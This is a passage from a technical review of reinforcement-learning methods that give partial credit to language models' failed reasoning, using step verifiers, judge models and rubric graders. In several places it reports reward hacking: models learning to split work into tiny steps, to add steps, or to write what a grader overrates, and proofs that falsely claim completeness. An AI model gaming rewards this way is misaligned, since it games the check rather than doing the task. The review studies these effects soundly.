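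These results don't directly contradict the time savings Kazemnejad and colleagues reported. They used nine continuations per step, fine-tuned their models on the task first, and measured how long VinePPO took to reach the best accuracy of other methods. Singh and colleagues adapted the method to their own training set-up and compared accuracy at a fixed budget. Still, the advantage disappeared under another reasonable set-up, so it is weak support for using continuations by default.

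Choosing problems more carefully improved training for some models and took less compute. Singh and colleagues predicted the model's success on 24 candidate problems before each update and trained mostly on those closest to 50%. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, with no significant gain on the other four. The gains came partly from training less on problems where every rollout failed, so the method doesn't address how to learn from those problems.

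The study also provides little evidence about unsolved problems, because its models could solve many of the problems from the start. Qwen2.5-1.5B began with about 21% accuracy on MATH problems of medium and high difficulty. If all problems had this success rate, 85% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. The real share is lower because difficulty varies, but ordinary GRPO clearly had many successes to learn from. On problems where GRPO gets no signal, using less compute per update is no advantage, and continuations could justify their extra compute if some partial solutions have a fair chance of success.

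## Scoring steps with trained verifiers and judge models

Scoring a step by its continuations fails when none of them reaches the correct answer, but a step verifier can still score the step because it was trained on labelled solutions to other problems. A general language model can also check steps without special training. Neither method requires the model being trained to solve the problem, so both can rank responses that are all wrong, although their judgements may be less accurate on harder problems.

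### What a step verifier outputs

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released the first large set of step labels with their paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labeled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used a verifier trained on these labels to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Because human labels are expensive, Math-Shepherd and later work instead labeled each step using continuations from it. These labels measure a step's usefulness, not its correctness.

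A typical verifier reads the problem and the response and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) puts a marker after each step and reads the score there. The verifier processes text from left to right, so later steps can't change the score of an earlier one. A judge model instead reads the whole response, including the wrong answer, before naming the first step that contains an error.

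Replacing the correctness check with verifier scores can produce a much weaker model. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the product of the verifier's step scores. The model averaged 10.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, versus 24.8% with ordinary GRPO. Recent methods therefore limit how far the scores can influence training.

### Ranking wrong responses by their first error

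Stepwise guided policy optimization (SGPO), first published in 2025, gives each wrong response a single score. A judge model finds the first wrong step, and R is the share of the response's steps that come before it. A correct response earns 1, and a wrong one earns

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R − γ)))

where β sets how steeply the reward rises and γ is the value of R at which it reaches 0.5.

Suppose all four rollouts in a group fail. Each has six steps, and their first errors are in steps 4, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

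| First error | Share of steps before it | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| Step 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.86 |
| Step 2 | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.72 |
| Step 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

Training now favours the response that stayed correct longest. But every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the wrong fourth step also becomes more likely.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, trained five models on AIME problems from 1997 to 2023 and tested them on nine mathematics benchmarks. They used the judge only for all-failed groups in the first three of twelve passes through the data, which added at most about 2.5% to the training time. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

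| Model | No training | GRPO | SGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9 | 63.7 | 64.9 to 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.9 | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

The range for the first model covers four judges. SGPO led GRPO by 0.7 to 2.5 points but trailed it on some individual benchmarks. On AIME 2025, for example, the Llama model scored 24.6% with SGPO and 28.3% with GRPO.

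According to the conference abstract of *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, one advantage of the method is that the judge doesn't have to produce correct answers itself. In the experiments, however, the judge received a reference solution with each response. The results therefore show that a judge can locate errors when it has a solution to compare with, but not how well it would do without one.

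These averages also don't show whether the models learned to solve the problems they had always failed. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing this in a separate experiment, in which they sampled six responses per problem and trained only on groups where all six were wrong. Average accuracy on four test benchmarks rose by 1.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. On the full set of problems that the training groups came from, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 30.1% for the smaller model and rose from 34.6% to 36.5% for the larger. They don't report separate results for the problems with six failures.

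Their mathematical analysis shows what credit for early steps can and can't do. They consider a problem with two steps, where the model gets the first right with probability p and then the second with probability q. For groups of two rollouts, the average updates towards the correct steps are proportional to:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | p(1 − p)q | pq(1 − q) |
| SGPO | p(1 − p) | p²q(1 − q) |

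If p is 0.5 and q is 0.001, SGPO makes the update to the first step 1,000 times larger than GRPO does. The update to the second step is half as large, and it is proportional to q under both methods. Credit for the first step therefore gives the model more chances to try the second, but the model still has to find the second step by sampling.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which rewards a wrong response only for the steps before its first error. VPPO scores each step with the verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. Tokens before that step get a reward of α = 0.5, tokens from that step onwards get 0, and every token of a correct response gets 1.

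VPPO also withholds the reward from the tokens just before the error, up to the number of tokens in the problem statement. Without this cut, the model learned to split its work into many tiny steps. Liu and colleagues then average the rewards over the tokens of each response and subtract the group mean of these averages, without dividing by the standard deviation.

Take the same group of four failed responses, with 60 tokens in each step and in the problem statement. In the first response, the fourth step is wrong, so 180 tokens come before the error. The cut removes 60 of them, which leaves the first two steps with a reward. The average reward for this response is 0.5 × 120/360 = 0.167. The averages for the other three are 0, 0 and 0.083, so the group mean is 0.0625. With some illustrative verifier scores, the six steps receive:

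| Step | Verifier score | Reward | VPPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.97 | 0.5 | +0.44 |
| 2, correct | 0.95 | 0.5 | +0.44 |
| 3, correct | 0.91 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 4, wrong | 0.35 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 5, follows from step 4 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 6, wrong answer | 0.42 | 0 | −0.06 |

Training makes the first two steps more likely and the rest slightly less likely. The third step is correct but is penalized because it falls within the cut. The fifth step gets no reward even though its score is above 0.8, because only the first error matters. If the response with the error in its first step had been correct instead, the group mean would be 0.31, and the penalty from step 3 onwards would grow to −0.31. With enough correct responses in the group, even the good early steps would get a negative advantage. Liu and colleagues set such negative advantages to zero for the most capable of their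 three models.

The method tolerates some verifier errors better than others. On 1,700 wrong solutions with known first errors, the verifier found the exact step in 63.2% of cases, stopped too early in 25.0%, stopped too late in 7.3% and found no error in 4.5%. Only stopping too late rewards a wrong step. Stopping too early withholds some deserved reward, and a response in which the verifier finds no error earns no reward.

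The next table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks and pass@128 on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, both as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, VPPO | Pass@128, untrained | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 35.4 | 47.0 | 49.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 38.0 | 48.6 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 44.8 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 70.6 |

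VPPO's gain in pass@128 over GRPO equals between one and a half and four AIME problems. This suggests that VPPO helped the models solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts. But Liu and colleagues don't track individual problems through training, so they don't measure success on problems that a model never solved beforehand.

Before proposing the method, the researchers studied AIME 2025 problems that a partly trained model had failed in all 32 attempts. For eight of these, at least one continuation from the correct beginning of a failed response reached the right answer. Extra attempts alone, rather than the correct beginnings, could explain much of this result, because the model could make up to 1,024 continuations per problem. At a fixed success rate of 0.2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 6% in 32 attempts and 87% in 1,024.

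Liu and colleagues also compared VPPO with their own implementation of SGPO, which averaged 32.4% on Qwen3-4B-Base, below GRPO's 33.7%. This may not be a fair test of SGPO. They used constants that SGPO's authors had emailed them, which differ from the published ones. With the emailed constants, a wrong response can earn at most 0.00005. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences between such small rewards, but how much depends on the small constant added to the denominator.

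Theory also favours VPPO in a simplified problem with H steps, two choices at each step and one correct path. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 2^H/H with binary rewards, but only slightly faster than H with VPPO and a perfect verifier. With 20 steps, about one random attempt in a million succeeds, but half get the first step right, so the model can learn the path one step at a time. The proof depends on this even chance at every step, so it doesn't cover problems that require a step the model almost never writes.

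### Using the verifier only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, and uses the step verifier only when every response in the group is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every rollout on 45.6% of the MATH training problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass of ordinary GRPO.

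In these groups, the credit for a step is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. VeriGate subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The table applies this to two failed responses, the first with the scores from the VPPO example and the second with a low score throughout:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
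|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response: score | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| First response: sum from this step on | 4.48 | 3.51 | 2.56 | 1.65 | 1.30 | 0.42 |
| First response: advantage | +2.30 | +1.50 | +0.72 | −0.03 | −0.32 | −1.04 |
| Second response: score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second response: sum from this step on | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
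| Second response: advantage | +0.09 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.65 | −0.89 | −1.14 |

The good beginning of the first response gets the most credit, as intended. But when all scores are positive, the sum also depends on how many steps remain, so the poor first step of the second response gets a small positive advantage, and the last step of any response tends to get a negative one.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if all the sums in a group rise by the same amount or grow by the same factor, so a writing style that has only this effect gets no extra credit. The proof doesn't cover responses that gain credit by adding steps, because the added steps raise the sums for early steps more than for late ones.

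They trained 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models on MATH and report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% and 12%. These figures average the relative gains on six benchmarks, which gives a lot of weight to benchmarks with low scores. On AIME 2024, for example, the larger model solved three of 30 problems instead of two, which counts as a 50% improvement. Average accuracy across the benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger.

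Restricting the verifier to all-failed groups mattered more than summing the scores. The smaller model averaged 21.7% without the restriction, and 25.3% with the restriction but without the sums. Even with the crude reward based on the product of step scores, the average was 26.7% when Agrawal and colleagues used that reward only in all-failed groups.

Their most relevant experiment for unsolved problems used 2,969 MATH problems on which every sampled response still failed after one pass of GRPO. They trained the original 1.5-billion-parameter model on these problems alone, using GRPO, the product of scores or VeriGate. Correctness on this set stayed close to zero with all three methods, but average accuracy on the six test benchmarks was 14.9% after GRPO, 23.4% after training on the product of scores and 24.7% after VeriGate.

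Step scores thus led to much better test results than GRPO without teaching the model to solve many of its training problems. The model may have learned habits that helped on easier problems, such as finishing within the 512-token limit. The comparison also lacks scores from before training, so we can't tell how much of the gap is improvement over the untrained model.

Agrawal and colleagues also claim that VeriGate more quickly reduces the number of problems with no correct response, but the graph they cite instead shows the share of responses with high verifier scores.

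### Centring the scores of wrong responses

PROGRS, a method from Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, uses verifier scores in every group but is designed to keep them from favouring wrong answers overall. A version of the same 7-billion-parameter verifier estimates a range for the chance of success after each step, and PROGRS uses the middle estimate as the step's score.

PROGRS combines the step scores into a single response score, S. It divides the response into blocks of three steps and lowers the score of blocks whose step scores vary a lot. Three scores of 0.9 give a block score of 0.90, while scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 have the same average but give 0.75. S is the average of the block scores.

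For wrong responses, PROGRS then subtracts the average S of all wrong responses to the same problem. In one example, a well-written but wrong solution has a score of 0.736 and the average is 0.643, so its centred score is 0.093. Correct responses keep their full score. The final advantage is

A = A_outcome + λ × (score after centring)

where A_outcome is the usual GRPO advantage and λ is a weight. If every response fails, A_outcome is zero and only the centred scores remain. As in SGPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the tokens in wrong steps.

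Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring reduces noise without changing the average update. This is true if the model never solves the problem, because adding the same number to every response has no effect on average. If the model sometimes succeeds, adding a positive number only to wrong responses would encourage failure. Centring removes that number and so changes the average update, which is probably why it helps.

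When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on the hardest level of MATH with eight rollouts per problem, its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 35.6% with PROGRS and 30.7% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only final answers. DAPO with 16 rollouts reached 31.5%. Comparing methods by rollouts leaves out the compute used to run the verifier. PROGRS also showed no clear advantage on a 7-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 42.1% and the better outcome-only baseline averaged 42.6%.

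One comparison by Rezaei Ravari and colleagues suggests that much of the gain came from problems the model could already solve sometimes. They tested a version that subtracts the average score of all responses, correct and incorrect. With four rollouts, it scored 63.8% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, while PROGRS scored 74.1%. The two versions subtract the same number when every response in a group is wrong, so the 10-point difference must come mainly from groups with at least one correct response. They report pass@k only up to k = 10 and give no separate results for problems with zero base success.

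### Learning from failures without judging steps

Training can also use all-failed groups without a verifier. RL-ZVP, which Le and colleagues introduced in *No Prompt Left Behind* in 2025, penalises every response in such a group. The penalty is smaller at tokens where the model was more uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, so that training doesn't discourage the model from trying alternatives there. The method has no information about which steps are correct.

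Le and colleagues report that RL-ZVP improves accuracy over GRPO by up to 8.6 points on six mathematics benchmarks. This is larger than the average gains of SGPO, VPPO and VeriGate, but it is a best result rather than an average, and it comes from different models and training data. RL-ZVP also learns from groups in which every response is correct, so learning from failed groups may account for only part of its gain. Its main results are also benchmark scores, which don't show whether a model learned to solve problems that the base model never solved.

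RL-ZVP still weakens the case that the other methods work because they judge steps. The overtraining study described earlier also weakens it, since it raised pass@256 only by penalising wrong answers to problems the model failed in all eight attempts. An update on an all-failed group might help by keeping the model's responses varied or by discouraging habits that lead to failure, even if it doesn't identify the correct steps.

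The main comparisons for the four step-scoring methods don't include RL-ZVP. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same all-failed groups in three ways: with real step scores, with the same scores shuffled among the steps, and with a uniform penalty. If real scores did no better than the other two on problems the model had failed thousands of times, the verifier's scoring of individual steps would be adding little.

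## Partial marks from language-model graders for proofs and research tasks

The step verifiers described so far worked on problems with a short final answer, and that answer still determined whether a response was correct. Proofs, medical advice and plans for experiments often have no such answer, so researchers have another language model, the grader, mark the whole response, usually against a rubric.

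### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They collected about 5,000 problems from an online forum and past competitions and had Gemini 3 Pro, a proprietary Google model, write a rubric for each. During training, a 20-billion-parameter grader read the problem, the rubric and the proof, and returned a whole-number mark from 0 to 7, the scale olympiad examiners use. This mark was the reward for the whole response.

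In one of the problems, a sequence starts at 1, and each later term is a fixed number c plus the number of divisors of the previous term. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. A number m has at most m/2 + 1 divisors, because every divisor except m itself is at most m/2. Each term is therefore at most half the previous one plus c + 1, so no term exceeds 2c + 2. The terms can take only finitely many values, so some value must recur, and because each term determines the next, the sequence repeats from there.

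The rubric for this problem has three parts: checkpoints that earn points, zero-credit items that earn nothing, and deductions. These are its main entries:

| Part | What the proof does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | States or proves the bound on the number of divisors | 1 point |
| Checkpoint | Bounds each term by half the previous one plus a constant | 2 points |
| Checkpoint | Concludes that the whole sequence is bounded | 2 points |
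| Checkpoint | Shows that some value must come up again | 1 point |
| Checkpoint | Explains why the sequence then repeats | 1 point |
| Zero-credit item | Assumes that the sequence is bounded and concludes that it repeats | 0 points |
| Zero-credit item | Proves the result only for particular values of c | 0 points |
| Deduction | Uses a divisor bound that is false for small numbers | −1 point |
| Deduction | Proves boundedness but not that a value must come up again | At most 5 points |

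Suppose all four rollouts in a group are incomplete. The rubric separates them, and GRPO turns the marks into advantages:

| Incomplete proof | Points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the sequence is bounded | 0 | −1.17 |
| States the divisor bound and stops | 1 | −0.65 |
| Also bounds each term by the previous one | 3 | 0.39 |
| Also proves that the whole sequence is bounded | 5 | 1.43 |

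A response earns the 5 points in the last row by proving that the sequence is bounded, a result that holds even if the response never finishes the full proof. The single point for the divisor bound is weaker evidence of progress, because a response can earn it by stating the bound without proof. That does little harm here, since the bound takes one line to prove, but on another problem the unproven statement could be the hard part.

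The entries in a rubric can also depend on each other. Another QED-Nano rubric, for a problem about counting pairs of grid paths that don't intersect, gives 1 point for finding the total number of pairs, but no credit for that total if the response makes no progress on counting the intersecting pairs. The grader therefore has to read the rest of the response before awarding the point.

### What experts found wrong with the rubrics

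Qu and colleagues took their rubric format from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). There, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each rubric from the problem and its official solution, with instructions to treat the solution as correct and to assign at least 4 points to the main idea and at most 3 to routine work. If a problem had several valid approaches, the rubric was to list a separate chain of checkpoints for each, and a proof would receive its highest total from any one chain. If several deductions applied, only the largest would count.

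Two experts rated 36 of these rubrics on a scale from 0 to 3, and both gave at least 2 to all but one. Their written comments were more critical, and the most serious complaint was that many rubrics gave points for stating a lemma, definition or formula without a proof or any sign of why it mattered. QED-Nano's point for the divisor bound shows that the later rubrics didn't entirely avoid this.

The experts also complained that the points usually followed the steps of the official solution. For one problem from a 2024 olympiad, the human examiners had given partial credit according to how strong a bound the contestant proved, while the generated rubrics gave credit for steps in the official argument. A contestant who proved a weaker but useful bound by another method could earn points from the examiners but few or none under the generated rubrics. Training a model with such a rubric would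 give little reward for exploring that method. Separate chains help only if the model writing the rubric can identify alternative methods in advance.

Ma and colleagues then tested how well language models could apply the rubrics. Experts marked 435 proofs that three strong models had written for 145 competition problems. OpenAI's o3, given the rubric and the official solution, differed from the experts by 0.96 points on average and came within one point of them 76.5% of the time. Taking the median of five runs improved these figures to 0.93 points and 77.7%. Two experts marking the same proof agreed within one point 87.5% of the time.

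Since GRPO compares responses to the same problem, the order of the marks matters more than their exact values. Marks from a single o3 run had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the experts' marks. If no marks were tied, this would mean that the grader put about three in four pairs of proofs in the same order as the experts.

Part of this agreement came from using the same rubric. When Ma and colleagues generated new rubrics with the same model and prompt, the average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. The experts could also read an AI-written judgement before deciding on a mark, which may have brought their marks closer to the grader's.

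Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs on which the grader and the experts disagreed most. The grader gave too many points to some proofs that followed the rubric's structure but rested on a false central claim, and it sometimes treated a fatal error as a missing explanation. It gave too few points to some correct proofs because they began with a failed attempt, and it sometimes penalised the same mistake twice.

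Despite these errors, the marks were useful for choosing among proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and the grader picked the one it marked highest. Experts gave these picks 4.14 points on average, compared with 2.48 when o3 only judged each proof correct or incorrect. Always picking the best proof would have earned 4.62. Partial marks help find the better of several imperfect proofs, as a reward for GRPO must also do. But Ma and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on the marks.

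### How QED-Nano's grader was chosen

A grader for training also has to be fast, because it marks 1,024 proofs in every batch. Qu and colleagues compared candidate graders on two sets of proofs: 438 solutions to 22 competition problems, marked by human judges, and solutions to 60 of their training problems, marked by Gemini 3 Pro.

Each grader's average mark for a problem was subtracted from its individual marks, and the reference marks were adjusted the same way before the two were compared. If the reference marks are 1, 3 and 5, a grader that gives 2, 4 and 6 therefore has an error of zero. This makes sense because GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward.

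On the human-marked solutions, the average error for the same grader ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 points across five prompts. A strict prompt with instructions to follow the rubric gave the lowest error. Ma and colleagues had similarly found that a strict prompt helped weaker graders but made o3 less accurate. Under the QED-Nano prompt, the grader should give equivalent credit to a proof that uses another valid method, but should also penalise missing rubric steps. With rubrics that tend to follow the official solution, an unusual but correct proof may lose some points under such a prompt.

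A larger grader was only slightly more accurate. On the training problems, GPT-OSS-20B had an average error of 1.19 points and the 120-billion-parameter version had 1.16, so Qu and colleagues chose the smaller model. Giving the smaller model a reference solution as well as the rubric raised its error to 1.26. Similarly, five of the six graders in Ma and colleagues' study did better with the rubric alone than with the rubric and the official solution. A rubric written from a solution already contains its main steps, so these graders still depend on someone having solved the problem.

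An average error of 1.2 points is more than many single checkpoints are worth, and GRPO can magnify even a one-point error when the other marks in the group are equal. Random errors largely average out over many updates, but training reinforces any feature that the grader regularly overrates.

An error of 1.2 is also hard to judge because Qu and colleagues don't report the average spread of the reference marks. A grader that gave every proof the same mark would have an error equal to that spread, which could be small if most of the proofs were poor.

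### What training on marks added

Qu and colleagues first fine-tuned QED-Nano on proofs by a 685-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which improved its proofs before reinforcement learning began. They then trained it on the rubric marks. For the best results, they added a search at test time that writes many proofs, combines them into new ones over several rounds and holds a knockout tournament among the proofs from the last round. The table shows average scores in percent. IMO-ProofBench and ProofBench test proofs, which Gemini 3 Pro grades with partial marks, and IMO-AnswerBench tests final answers.

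| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With test-time search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all the improvement before search came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 0.5 points there, well within the reported uncertainty, but it added 11.6 points on ProofBench and 10.0 on IMO-AnswerBench. Search added another 9 to 18 points, but on IMO-ProofBench it used about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

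The trained model also scored higher than its grader, GPT-OSS-20B, which got 38.3%, 38.4% and 61.5% on the three benchmarks when it attempted the problems itself. A grader with a rubric can thus help train a model that writes better proofs than the grader does, although much of QED-Nano's ability came from its larger teacher.

The proof scores are averages of partial marks, so a rise from 33% to 45% could come from more complete proofs, better incomplete ones or both. IMO-AnswerBench gives no partial credit, so the gain there means more correct final answers. But some of that gain may have come from the model learning to finish within the length limit. After fine-tuning, it often repeated itself, and early in reinforcement learning about 60% of its rollouts exceeded the limit. No comparison run rewarded only complete proofs, so the partial marks may not explain the gain.

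A team member with experience in judging such proofs checked a sample of the results. Their marks mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's, which were occasionally slightly higher. The one large disagreement was over a long computation for a 2025 IMO problem, which the human judged incorrect. This check makes it less likely that the higher scores only reflect biases in Gemini's grading, but it covered few proofs and the judge wasn't independent of the project.

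### Why problems with no success were left out

Qu and colleagues mostly used QED-Nano's marks to rank proofs on problems the model could already solve some of the time, although partial marks could in principle also teach a model something about problems it has never solved. To use computing time efficiently, they removed problems on which no rollout succeeded. They also removed easy problems, and they chose 16 rollouts per problem partly because only 2–3% of problems then had no successful rollout.

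The likely reason is that a small model's failed proofs seldom earn any points. Ma and colleagues had experts mark proofs by Qwen3-4B, an earlier model of the same size, on 36 recent competition problems. It averaged 0.92 points out of 7, and 70% of its proofs earned zero. The share of zeros must be higher on problems the model never solves. If 95% of its proofs on such a problem earn zero, all 16 rollouts in a group will earn zero 44% of the time, and in most other groups only one or two will earn points. An average grading error of more than a point could easily swamp the signal from those one or two proofs.

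Still, the removed problems might have been useful. Qu and colleagues selected problems based on the model's performance before fine-tuning, which then nearly doubled its score on IMO-ProofBench. Some of the problems it had never solved may have become solvable by the time reinforcement learning began. For harder problems, they suggest giving the model hints, such as a plan taken from a known solution, which would add information that a mark can't provide.

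### Checking the grader's criticisms

DeepSeekMath-V2, the model that generated QED-Nano's fine-tuning examples, was trained with a different kind of grader, which applies the same three-level rubric to every problem (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A complete and rigorous proof earns 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details earns 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap earns 0.

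Under the three-level rubric, a proof earns the middle mark only if it is nearly finished. In the divisor problem, a response that bounds each term by the previous one and then stops earns 3 of 7 points under QED-Nano's rubric, but it would earn 0 under the three-level rubric because most of the argument is missing. The three-level rubric is therefore of little use for measuring progress on a problem far beyond the model's ability. It doesn't require an official solution, but the grader has to find the errors without one.

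To train this grader, which they call a verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to mark a sample. The verifier writes an analysis of each proof and predicts its mark. If it predicts s′ and the expert gave s, it earns

1 − |s′ − s|

as long as its response has the right format. Predicting 0.5 for a worthless proof earns 0.5, and predicting 1 earns nothing.

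This reward doesn't depend on whether the errors the verifier reports are real. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a case, a verifier that predicts 0.5 but objects to a correct line still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the errors in an analysis exist and whether they justify the predicted mark. They multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, which is also 0, 0.5 or 1, so a correct mark with an invented error can now earn nothing.

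With this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted marks stayed just as accurate. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and training had rewarded the verifier for scoring well on this measure. Ratings from new experts would be better evidence that the criticisms had become more truthful.

The model that writes the proofs must also mark its own work. Its reward is

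R = 0.76 × proof mark + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high if the model's mark for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts its reasons. The table shows some possible rewards, if the meta-verifier gives 1 to an honest assessment and 0 to a false claim that the proof is complete:

| Proof | The model's assessment of it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
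| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Complete | 0.38 |
| Fatal error | Fatal error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Complete | 0 |

This reward can distinguish between four worthless proofs. If one response admits its fatal error and the other three claim success, GRPO favours the honest one. This trains the model to recognise failure but gives it no information about how to solve the problem. Recognising failure may still help indirectly, because the model can then revise its proof. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the proofs improved over more rounds of checking and revising, although the marks showing this improvement also came from the verifier.

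As the model improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the marking of new training examples. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports an error. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If the meta-verifier confirms no errors, the proof gets a mark of 1. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. They report that the automatic marks agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

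With a large search at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's grades. The results show that a trained grader can guide a model to complete proofs of very hard problems. But the search began with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and ran for up to 16 rounds, so we can't tell how much training contributed. Shao and colleagues also don't compare their reward with one given only for complete proofs.

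### Questions without a single right answer

For many questions in medicine and science, two good answers can differ in content as well as wording. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such questions, about 20,000 in each field. OpenAI models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. In one version of the method, the grader decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

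r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A pitfall criterion, which is met by avoiding a common mistake, has a weight of 0.9.

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether aspirin is safe for a headache. An illustrative rubric could have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
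|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that aspirin with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding (essential) | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Suggests paracetamol instead (important) | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the headache persists (optional) | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Doesn't tell the patient to stop taking warfarin (pitfall) | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Both responses meet criteria worth 1.9 out of 2.9, although only A gives the most important warning. An empty response would score 0.31 out of 1 because it avoids the pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and got better results overall when the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The grader can then treat a missing warning as decisive, but its mark is harder to trace to particular criteria.

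They compared several rewards on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians. The rubric rewards in this table all use the single mark from 1 to 10:

| Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
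| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the grader a reference answer improved the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Rubrics written by a model did about as well as rubrics written by people, as long as the model had a good answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat marking against a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though they say it performs significantly better.

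In the main comparisons, the same small model, GPT-4o mini, marked responses both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the improvement on HealthBench may come from learning to write responses that this grader marks highly. GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test because it has an answer key. Rubric training beat training on a plain overall mark there by up to 7% in relative terms, so the benefit extended beyond this grader's marks, but it was modest.

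Rubrics can also supplement checks against a known answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubric methods, reports that in one experiment, using answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either reward alone.

A high mark from such a rubric means that the response contains what the rubric's writer expected of a good answer, but the response may still include a false statement that no criterion covers. These tasks also have no natural point at which a question counts as solved. Whether every rollout has failed depends on the pass mark someone chooses, so "zero base success" has no fixed meaning.

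### Research plans

A research plan is even harder to mark because its real test comes later, when someone carries it out. Suppose a model has to plan an experiment to find out whether a new fertiliser increases wheat yields. A rubric could give 2 points for including untreated plots, 2 for assigning the plots at random, 1 for defining how to measure yield, 1 for using enough plots and 1 for staying within budget.

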